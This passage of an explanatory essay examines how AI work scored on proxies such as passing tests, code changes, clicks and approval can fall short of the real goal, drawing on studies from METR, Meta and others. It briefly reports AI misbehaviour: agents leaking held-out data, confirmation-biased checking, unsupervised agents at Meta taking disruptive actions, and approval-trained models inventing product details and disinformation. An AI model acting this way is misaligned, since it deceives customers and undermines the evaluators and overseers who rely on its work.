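With **held-back data**, the analyst searches freely on one part of the data and tests the chosen finding once on the rest. This restores the 5% false positive rate, but the final test has less data. If a test on the full dataset would detect a real effect 80% of the time, the same test on half of it will do so only about 51% of the time. The held-back part can be used only once, because testing 20 false findings on it brings back the 64% chance that at least one will pass. The method also requires that the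 agent have no access to the held-back part during the search. *Beyond fabrication* cites evidence that agents leak held-out data when they can.

### AI that finds errors

The same speed makes AI useful for checking. At Meta, Daley and colleagues' agent took ten minutes to find that a measure looked wrong because the system counted it twice on days when experiment versions changed. They estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

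Agents can also rerun published research. Alizadeh and colleagues had theirs reproduce 72 coefficients from the original immigration study. With the study's code, the agents matched everything except one significance marker, which was wrong in the published table (two stars instead of one). Without the code, they rarely matched the exact numbers, partly because the paper left out several choices about which respondents to include. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that when agents failed to reproduce social science results, the main reason was that the papers described their methods incompletely.

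A checker can be biased too. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a test in which a prompt that favoured confirmation cut Codex's detection rate for irreproducible results from 90% to 60%. Agents also make ordinary statistical mistakes. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme data points but still fitted a straight line, and reported a strong relationship that came entirely from those points.

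Other AI reviewers are too critical. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) found that language models almost never approved flawed research methods, even when the user sounded confident or claimed authority. But they often recommended revising sound methods, and different products gave different verdicts on the same text. So someone who knows the subject has to check each objection, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

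## Code that passes tests, and more of it

AI seems well suited to programming because a computer can check much of the work. A company can run thousands of tests on new code in minutes without anyone reading it. It takes much longer to find out whether the code gives the company what it needs: features that work, keep working when customers do something unexpected, and are easy to change a year later.

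In the meantime, companies rely on proxies. The most important is whether the code passes its tests, each of which runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Companies also use automatic checkers, which scan code for duplicated lines, convoluted logic and patterns that often cause bugs. Many also count the changes their developers make. All of these measures can improve without the software getting better. Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of, automatic checkers don't take the code's purpose into account, and a count of changes includes fixes for recent mistakes along with new features.

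### A change that passes every check

Suppose an online shop gives its customers a 10% discount unless their contract sets a different one. Its program, written in Python, looks up the discount like this:

```python
def discount(customer):
    if customer.discount is None:
        return 10
    return customer.discount
```

The value `None` means that the contract doesn't mention a discount. A developer asks an AI assistant to tidy up the program, and it shortens the function:

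```python
def discount(customer):
    return customer.discount or 10
```

The shop has two tests for this function. One checks that a customer whose contract doesn't mention a discount gets 10%, and the other checks that a customer whose contract specifies 25% gets 25%. The new version passes both. It is also shorter and simpler than the old one, so the style checker reports no problems. A coverage report, which measures how much of the code the tests run, shows 100%.

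But Python treats zero as "false", so `0 or 10` gives 10. The shop's wholesale customers already pay low prices, and their contracts set the discount at zero. After the change, they get 10% off. If there are 50 of them and each spends £2,000 a month, the shop loses £10,000 a month. They have little reason to complain, like the policyholders Kerr's insurance company overpaid.

When someone finally notices the mistake, the repair counts as another change. The new test for zero discounts may count too, in which case the mistake has raised the number of changes from one to three.

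A human programmer could easily have made the same mistake. A reviewer who knew about the wholesale contracts might have caught it, so it matters how often code that passes its tests would also satisfy someone who knows the project.

### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of AI coding, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent tries to fix each problem, and an automatic grader runs tests to check the fix. METR (2026) asked maintainers of some of these projects whether they would accept the AI's fixes.

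METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the programming tools Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), 265 of which had passed the automatic grader. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

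The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had already been merged into the projects. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR counted 68% as a score of 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the automatic grader scored the models an average of 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers did, with a standard error of 2.7. Even allowing for their strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the human changes for comparison, METR would have found a gap of 34.9 points and attributed to the AI about ten points that these reviewers would have deducted from human work too.

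The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain. Others fixed the problem but broke something else, or didn't fix it at all, despite passing the tests. The mix differed between models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests and didn't properly fix the problem.
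- Claude Opus 4 got few additional changes accepted. Its main advance over 3.7 Sonnet was that many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

The maintainers' verdicts also improved, so this is a shortfall. They may have improved more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 and the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference is in the opposite direction. There is good evidence that the gap exists, but only weak evidence that it was growing.

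Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the work. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. For example, an agent might fix a missed convention in a minute after one comment.

The conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed tests. They agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI, but they may also have recognised some of the old human changes and favoured them. Most of the fixes were probably small, since the human versions averaged about 17 lines. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025.

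METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid fixes by having the maintainers review the 31 changes that had failed. These changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for only one of them.

### Newer benchmarks and newer models

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be a harder and more realistic successor to SWE-bench Verified. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

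The flaws distort the score in both directions. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Experienced engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Other tests require details missing from the task description, so they reject working code.

A model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if all of the 19.7% it failed were broken. Its fix may be incomplete where the test was too lenient. If the test demanded unstated details, the model presumably guessed them or had seen the original solution in its training data. Neither kind of pass is much evidence of how the model would do on a company's own code.

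Other benchmarks try to measure directly whether a change is good enough to accept. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects set the criteria for FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part. This score doesn't show that METR's gap has widened, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and a change can fail simply because it doesn't work. METR's gap concerns changes that passed their tests.

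*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) suggests that the gap may now be fairly small for code quality. It tested the leading models of October 2026 and found a quality penalty on FrontierCode of only 1.25 to 7.59 points. Across thirteen models, those that solved more hard programming problems also had fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines of code (correlation −0.96). Their programs weren't noticeably faster, though.

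The same researchers found a much larger gap on security. On a benchmark called SusVibes, every leading model passed the functional tests on more tasks than the security tests, by 38 to 44 percentage points. A login page, for example, may pass tests that check whether it accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, yet expose the customer database to someone who types a database command into the password box.

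These results don't show that AI has made software less secure, because people write insecure code too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early study in which about 40% of the code GitHub's Copilot suggested in security-sensitive situations was vulnerable. It also cites user studies with partly conflicting results on whether programmers do worse with AI. Another study found that Copilot's code was not demonstrably less secure than human code. Calling the SusVibes gap a reversal would require knowing how people do on the same tasks.

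The change in code quality since METR's study is encouraging, but subtracting a FrontierCode penalty from METR's 24 points wouldn't show how much progress there has been. The measurements aren't directly comparable because METR used maintainers' judgments of finished changes, mostly small ones.

### Faster at first, more complex afterwards

A benchmark tests a change when it is new, but untidy code causes most of its problems later, when another developer has to understand it. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) followed open-source projects from January 2024 to August 2025 to see what happened after a project adopted Cursor, a code editor whose AI agent can edit many files, run programs and fix errors.

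The researchers identified projects that had adopted Cursor by the configuration files its users can add. They matched the 806 projects they found with 1,380 similar ones that had no such files, then compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if warnings from an automatic checker grew by 50% in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 15% in the similar projects, the researchers would attribute an increase of about 30% to Cursor (1.50 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.30).

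| Monthly measure | Average effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%, not significant |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
| Warnings from the automatic checker | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not significant |

The gain in speed was brief. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the increase in commits fell to about 15%, and after that the gains disappeared. The additional warnings and complexity remained. A team that evaluated Cursor after four weeks would have seen a large benefit and missed most of the problems.

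Most of the additional warnings came from the projects having more code. Once He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects, which suggests that the code written with Cursor was harder to follow than the same amount of code in those projects.

Code complexity probably slows developers down. He and colleagues estimate that when complexity doubles, a project adds 64.5% fewer lines the following month. But this can't fully explain why the gains vanished so quickly. By their estimates, complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel Cursor's benefit, far more than the increases they observed. They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their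 Cursor configuration, development was still faster.

All five measures are proxies. A developer who replaces 500 lines with 50 better ones counts as adding only 50 lines. An automatic checker raises false alarms, and its complexity score was designed for code that people write. The study didn't count bugs or ask users, so it offers no evidence about whether the software worked less well. It does offer reasonable evidence that these projects became harder to maintain, which would be a reversal on that part of the objective.

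Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, and a company with compulsory code review might have kept the complexity down. The tools also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. If newer models write cleaner code, as the October 2026 benchmarks suggest, the effect on complexity may now be smaller. But a project that grows faster will still accumulate warnings faster, even if every line is as good as before.

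Several researchers have since tried to follow AI-written code after a project accepts it, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) is subtitled "How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict". Survival alone doesn't show that code is good. Code can remain unchanged for a year because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because nobody dares to touch it.

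### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

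By 2025, many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They estimated the following effects for someone who had adopted all three kinds of tool:

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
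| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An AI company could truthfully advertise the seventeenfold increase in the first row, while a customer waiting for new versions would see 30% more of them. The pattern had already appeared with weaker tools, as autocomplete alone increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

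Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it, and they haven't become seventeen times faster at any of this. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that a lot more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage where code and review count equally, that elasticity gives

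output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without adding review raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and adding more code can't raise it further. If that output goes through a second stage of the same kind, the gain shrinks from 26% to 10%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows how a huge increase in code can produce only a small increase in final output.

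A release is still a proxy, because people may not want the new version. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome and hardly at all at SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

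The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't show which. Either way there is a shortfall, because developers released more software than before but total use stayed about the same. Ratings and downloads are also weak measures of quality, and the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a tool with ten users may be worth a lot.

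### Code changes and incidents at Meta

In January 2026, leaders at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, drew up a plan called Project OT (Organisation Transformation), in which AI agents would take over much of the work of thousands of employees. Katie Paul of Reuters described the plan's collapse in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), using internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarises Reuters' figures, each compared with a year earlier.

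| Measure | Change | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | The proxy rose |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | A shortfall |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | A reversal in reliability, if AI caused it |
| Staff time spent resolving incidents | up to +70% | A reversal in upkeep costs, if AI caused it |

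The first two figures come from an early June post by Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth. Code changes rose to 3.2 times their earlier number, and changes that reached users rose to 1.36 times. If both figures described the same pool of work, the share of changes that reached users would have fallen by more than half. But Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, notes that the larger figure covers internal platforms and infrastructure. Many of those changes were never meant to become features, and some may have made the service cheaper or faster to run. The figures still indicate a shortfall, though perhaps a smaller one than they first suggest.

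The incident figures look worse because the goal itself appears to have suffered. But someone defending the AI tools could point out that incidents rose much less than code changes. Incidents per code change fell by about 56% in a year (1.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 0.44), so the average change had apparently become safer. Incidents per change that reached users rose only about 3%. A company that shipped a third more features without AI might also expect about a third more incidents.

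This defence would persuade an engineer who wants to know whether AI writes worse code than people do. It would matter much less to users, who notice how often the service fails, not how many changes its engineers made. The time figure is also harder to explain this way. Tina (2026), in *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工*, gives the increase as "up to" 70%. At that upper end, each incident took about 21% longer to resolve, which would make sense if engineers were repairing code that none of them had written or read closely.

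It is harder to tell whether AI was responsible, because Meta changed much else in the same year. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta laid off about 10% of its staff, some 8,000 people, on 20 May and moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week. *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026) reports that infrastructure and product teams lost a further 20% to 30% of their engineers to data-labelling work for AI training. Some of those who left were the only people with essential knowledge of their systems. Morale also fell sharply. These changes would probably have led to more incidents and slower fixes even at a company that used no AI agents.

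But some of the warnings came before the layoffs. Cornelißen writes that in March, infrastructure teams reported signs of declining reliability due to the increase in AI-generated code. In April, an internal post described unsupervised agents that took "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". These warnings make it likely that AI contributed to the incidents, but they don't show how much.

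To find out, Meta would have needed to compare incidents over the same months with a control group, such as similar teams that kept their staff and did not use agents. Without that comparison, the 40% could be due mostly to AI, mostly to the loss of experienced engineers, or to agents doing harm that those engineers would have prevented. Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but declined to comment on the disruption data.

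The best-known incident of that period also had a different cause from the others. In June, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House, by asking Meta's new AI support tool to replace the email address on the account. Giving the tool so much authority over accounts was a bad product decision, which Meta could have made regardless of how many code changes it shipped.

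Zuckerberg called off the second round of layoffs hours before the first. Reuters couldn't establish why, and Bosworth's post came out about two weeks later, so it would be wrong to conclude that the figures changed Zuckerberg's mind. In July, Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected and predicted progress within three to six months.

Other companies face the same increase in volume. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify responded by reviewing its quality controls. For example, it changed how it tests and monitors software and expanded its capacity to undo faulty changes. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has been using language models to write tests that catch bugs before a change goes live. Such a test could have saved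 the online shop £10,000 a month, if the model had included a discount of zero in the test.

### Ranking staff by tokens

Meta's rankings of employees by token use are even further from the objective than a count of code changes. Token use measures how much AI someone consumes, which is a cost. Suppose one engineer fixes a bug with a single request that uses 20,000 tokens, and another fixes the same bug with ten agents that together use 5 million. The second engineer scores 250 times as high on token use, and the company pays 250 times as much if each token costs the same.

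Lopopolo recounts that, before token rankings, companies judged developers by lines of code for decades, although critics warned that this rewarded wordy programs. Bill Gates compared it to "measuring progress on an airplane by how much it weighs". Lines of code at least end up in the product, but tokens may add nothing to it, as when someone climbs a ranking by asking an expensive model what to have for lunch.

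The rankings may have contributed to the 220% increase in code changes. An employee who needs to use more tokens can have agents rewrite old code nobody had complained about. Each rewrite adds to the count of changes, but it also gives someone else more to review and creates another chance of a mistake like the one with the wholesale discount. Enthusiasm for new tools would produce the same increase, though, and the published figures don't separate it from surrogation or gaming.

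Nicole Forsgren, who leads research and strategy at GitHub, helped develop a framework for measuring developers' work under which companies should never use activity counts alone to reward or penalise people. Token counts can still have legitimate uses. For example, a company that has just bought an AI tool can use them to see which teams haven't tried it yet, and ask them why. But once the counts affect someone's standing, they become unreliable even for this, because a team with no use for the tool has a reason to leave it running.

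## Clicks, engagement and sales

Online shops use clicks as a proxy for orders, much as software teams use passing tests as a proxy for working software. But a headline that gets more clicks can bring in fewer orders.

Suppose a shop shows 100,000 people its old headline for a kettle, then shows 100,000 similar people a headline written by an AI assistant. The click-through rate is the share of people who click, and the conversion rate is the share of those who click who then buy.

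| | Old headline | AI-written headline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 5% | 6% | +20% |
| Clicks | 5,000 | 6,000 | +20% |
| Conversion rate | 4% | 3% | −25% |
| Orders | 200 | 180 | −10% |

This is a reversal, since clicks rose and orders fell. A conversion rate can fall without causing harm, so the lower rate is not necessarily the problem.

### Curious clickers and lost buyers

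Suppose the new headline attracts the same 5,000 people as the old one, plus 1,000 who are just curious. The original 5,000 still place 200 orders. If none of the extra 1,000 buys anything, the conversion rate drops from 4% to 3.3% (200 ÷ 6,000), but the shop has lost no orders. If five of them buy a kettle, the shop has 205 orders but a conversion rate of only 3.4%, so a manager who chose headlines by conversion rate would reject the one that sells more.

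The important measure for the shop is orders per person who sees the headline, which is the click-through rate multiplied by the conversion rate. That was 5% × 4% = 0.20% with the old headline and 6% × 3% = 0.18% with the new one. When clicks rise by 20%, orders fall only if the conversion rate drops by more than a sixth (1 − 1/1.2). Here it dropped by a quarter, so curious clickers can't fully explain the drop. The shop must have lost at least 20 orders that the old headline would have brought in, and more if any of the curious clickers bought a kettle.

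The new headline could have lost buyers in several ways. A headline like "You won't believe what this kettle does" may put off serious buyers, who take it for junk and don't click. Someone who would have paid full price may click on a headline that seems to promise a discount, find that the discount applies to a different model, and leave annoyed. An advertising platform may also learn that a certain kind of person likes to click on the new headline, and show it to more of those people and fewer of the people who actually need a kettle.

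### When harmless clicks cost money

A thousand curious visitors cost a shop almost nothing if the headline is on its own website, but advertisers often pay for each click. Suppose a click costs £0.50 and the shop earns £30 on each order before advertising costs.

| | Clicks | Orders | Cost of clicks | Profit after advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old headline | 5,000 | 200 | £2,500 | £3,500 |
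| New headline, no buyers lost | 6,000 | 200 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| New headline, 20 orders lost | 6,000 | 180 | £3,000 | £2,400 |

In the middle row, the shop is £500 worse off even though the headline hasn't deterred anyone. The additional clickers would have to place 17 orders to make up the £500.

With a fixed budget, the shop can also lose orders. If it has only £2,500 to spend, the money runs out after 5,000 clicks, when about 83,000 people have seen the new headline. Those people place about 167 orders instead of 200, because the shop has spent money on clicks from curious people that it could have used to reach more buyers.

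*Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* tested AI-written search ads designed to get as many clicks as possible. Ads that people and AI wrote together performed better than ads by people alone or by standard language models, but they may also have cost more per click.

Even orders are only a proxy, because customers can return what they buy. If customers return 10% of the 200 kettles they ordered under the old headline, they keep 180. If the new headline exaggerates and they return 20% of the 180 they ordered under it, they keep 144. At that return rate, the shop would be worse off even if the new headline had raised orders to 210, because customers would keep only 168. If each customer who keeps a kettle normally buys one more thing from the shop within a year, the gap between 180 and 144 grows from 36 purchases to 72.

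### Training a model on clicks

According to *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), the standard way to make a language model write engaging headlines is to fine-tune it on A/B test results, because prompting alone typically doesn't work. One such dataset contains 32,487 headline tests from the website Upworthy. A model can learn from click data which headlines people click on, but not whether they were glad they clicked.

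*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses two additional models to steer a language model as it writes headlines. One steers it towards engaging wording and the other away from clickbait, and an editor can adjust the strength of each. This may keep headlines from exaggerating, but a shop using the method would still have to count its orders to find out whether sales rose.

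*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a very large test of a model trained on clicks. Meta's tool for advertisers suggests variations of their ad text, and they decide which ones to use. To train a new model for this tool, the researchers collected past ads that differed only in their text. They trained a reward model to predict which version of an ad had the higher click-through rate, then used it for reinforcement learning. They also had to penalise length because the model tended to write overly long ads.

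For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate a set of curated ads. The click-through rate was roughly 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%.

The study doesn't report sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click-through rate is a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. They still call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would follow if people who clicked were about as likely to buy as before. But a 6.3% fall in the conversion rate, for example from 4% to 3.75%, would have cancelled the gain in clicks.

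There's no particular reason to think this happened. Advertisers could reject any text that misdescribed their product, a safeguard that a fully automatic system wouldn't have. They also created 18.5% more ad variations with AdLlama, which the researchers take as a sign of satisfaction. But advertisers choosing among suggestions don't yet know how well each one will sell their product.

Using AI doesn't always improve even the proxy measure. The business school NYU Stern reports experiments in which ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. But *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* reports that ads personalised by AI for different groups of Meta's users got no significantly better response than ads without personalisation.

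### AI-made images at Taboola

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) does look at what people did after clicking. It uses data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites and gave advertisers a free AI image generator in 2023. Advertisers often run several versions of an ad at once, so the researchers could compare AI-generated and human-made images that the same advertiser had used in the same campaign, starting on the same day and leading to the same web page. They found 4,633 such ads from 202 advertisers.

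The AI images had an overall click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for the human-made ones, but the researchers found no significant difference when they compared only matching ads. Whether an image looked like AI mattered more. Among images that raters considered definitely human-made, the AI-generated ones had about 33% higher odds of a click. This advantage disappeared as images looked more artificial.

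Exner and colleagues also compared conversions per click for campaigns aimed at purchases and again found no significant difference. If their estimate is on the same scale as their click results, AI images had an 18% higher conversion rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5% to +46%. A 25% fall, as in the kettle example, is therefore very unlikely for the average AI image in this sample.

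That result is reassuring about AI images in general, but it's a weak test of whether pursuing clicks reduces sales, because these images didn't get more clicks on average. Only the ones that looked human-made did. The researchers found no sign that those images attracted visitors who were less interested, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. They also had no data on the web pages people reached after clicking.

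BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* describes a later version of the study, which again found stable conversion rates and no evidence that people clicked on AI images just out of curiosity.

### Experiments that measured sales

The best evidence on sales comes from a large online retailer with customers in more than 100 countries. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven randomised experiments run there from September 2023 to June 2024, with detailed sales data for five of them.

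| AI feature | Clicks | Share who bought | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | not reported | +21.7% | +16.3% |
| Better interpretation of search queries | +2.0% per product viewed | +1.2% | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | not reported | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Personalised push messages | +3.1% | +3.0% | +1.6%, not significant |
| Titles for Google ads | lower | −2.3%, not significant | −4.5%, not significant |

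The third column counts buyers as a share of everyone in the group, not just of those who clicked, so curious clickers can't drag it down. (For the Google ads, it is the share of products that sold at least once.)

The push messages are the closest match to the kettle headline. On one day in December 2023, the retailer sent notifications to 13.7 million people. Staff wrote about 2,000 different messages for the comparison group, and AI wrote nearly 2.7 million for the other. Only about 40% of the AI group received AI-written messages, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the table shows. Clicks rose by 3.1% and orders by 2.8%, although the increase in orders is significant only at the 10% level. The extra clicks therefore led to orders at about the usual rate. Customers in the AI group also returned 11.4% fewer of their orders.

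With AI-written titles, the Google ads got fewer views and clicks, and probably fewer sales. This wasn't a reversal either, since a manager who watched only clicks would have drawn the right conclusion. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which nobody had adapted to this kind of advertising, left out keywords that sellers normally include.

Some of the gains seem to come from giving customers more information. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose existing descriptions were under 50 words, but had no significant effect on products with longer ones. Return rates for products with AI-written descriptions fell by 3.9%. The chatbot's 16.3% gain is partly due to a low baseline, because customers in the comparison group got an automatic message that no one was available. In a separate comparison with human agents, customers who got the chatbot with a human as backup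 spent 11.5% more, but this result is significant only at the 10% level.

Neither returns nor customer ratings got significantly worse in any of the four experiments with such data. That is fairly good evidence that the AI didn't trick people into buying, though some customers may not bother to return a cheap item they dislike. The experiments lasted between one day and two months, too short to show whether customers kept coming back. Two of the researchers were consultants for the retailer and a third worked there.

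None of these field studies shows the feared reversal, but none tested the most worrying case, in which a model is trained on clicks and sales suffer. Meta trained a model to get clicks but didn't report sales. The studies that measured purchases looked at tools for answering questions, writing text or making images, and don't describe training any of them on clicks. A study that trained a model on clicks and then counted orders and returns would be much more informative. Until someone finds the reversal in the field, the kettle headline only illustrates what could happen.

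### More sales, less honesty

A headline can also benefit the seller while harming others. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience, then checked whether the models had become less truthful. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour.

They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, for three tasks: writing sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two competing messages, commented on them and picked one.

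The simpler training method taught the model to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. After training, each model competed against its original version on products, candidates and articles it hadn't seen. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for false or harmful content.

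El and Zou summarise the results as a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These numbers need some unpacking. The "increases" in sales and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% means that the simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. Nobody sold anything. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative to rates that were mostly low to begin with. For text feedback, the results were:

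| Model and task | Win rate against the original model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The sales result is weaker than it sounds. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive pitches come from different training methods. The simpler method produced the 6.3% gain, and it increased deceptive pitches by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from training with text feedback and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged exactly the same share before and after training.

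A second simulated audience, defined by characteristics such as age and income, gives better evidence. With that audience, training with text feedback raised Llama's rate of deceptive pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the rate was higher in every run after training than in any run before it.

The social media result for Qwen is much clearer. About three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation, and the three checks agreed closely. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. But Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often, so training on engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful.

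Training on simulated customers' preferences can reward invented details, because the customers saw only the pitches, not the original product description. For a watch case whose description didn't mention the material, one trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone", even though El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stick to the facts. A customer who can't check this claim has no reason to mark it down, and may prefer the more detailed pitch. Similarly, the graders in the earlier experiments on human approval rewarded convincing wrong answers.

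The training worked for the seller, at least in the simulation, but it made the sales pitches less honest. The harm falls on the customer who receives a case made of a different material than advertised, so the seller could check both clicks and orders without noticing a problem. Qwen's sales pitches were bad for both sides because they became somewhat more deceptive but hardly more successful.

The simulation can't establish whether the seller would benefit. Its customers had to choose one of two pitches for the same product, so they couldn't decide to buy nothing. They also never received the product, returned it, left an angry review or bought from the shop again. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge to catch and punish false claims, which might reduce the problem. They also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy,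 and in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) people chose the one by the trained Llama model. This suggests that the simulated audience's taste in descriptions was realistic, but these people didn't spend any money or find out what the product was like.

The models were also small, and companies may restrict this kind of training for the models they sell. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

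They add that the simulation would become more realistic if people started leaving their shopping to AI assistants, because the customer reading the sales pitch would then be a language model. Such an assistant could also look up what the watch case is made of, which the simulated customers could not do.

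## User approval and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The rating records whether the user liked the reply, not whether the reply was true or what happened when the user acted on it. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward in training a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Test users liked the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

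### An additional reward for thumbs-up

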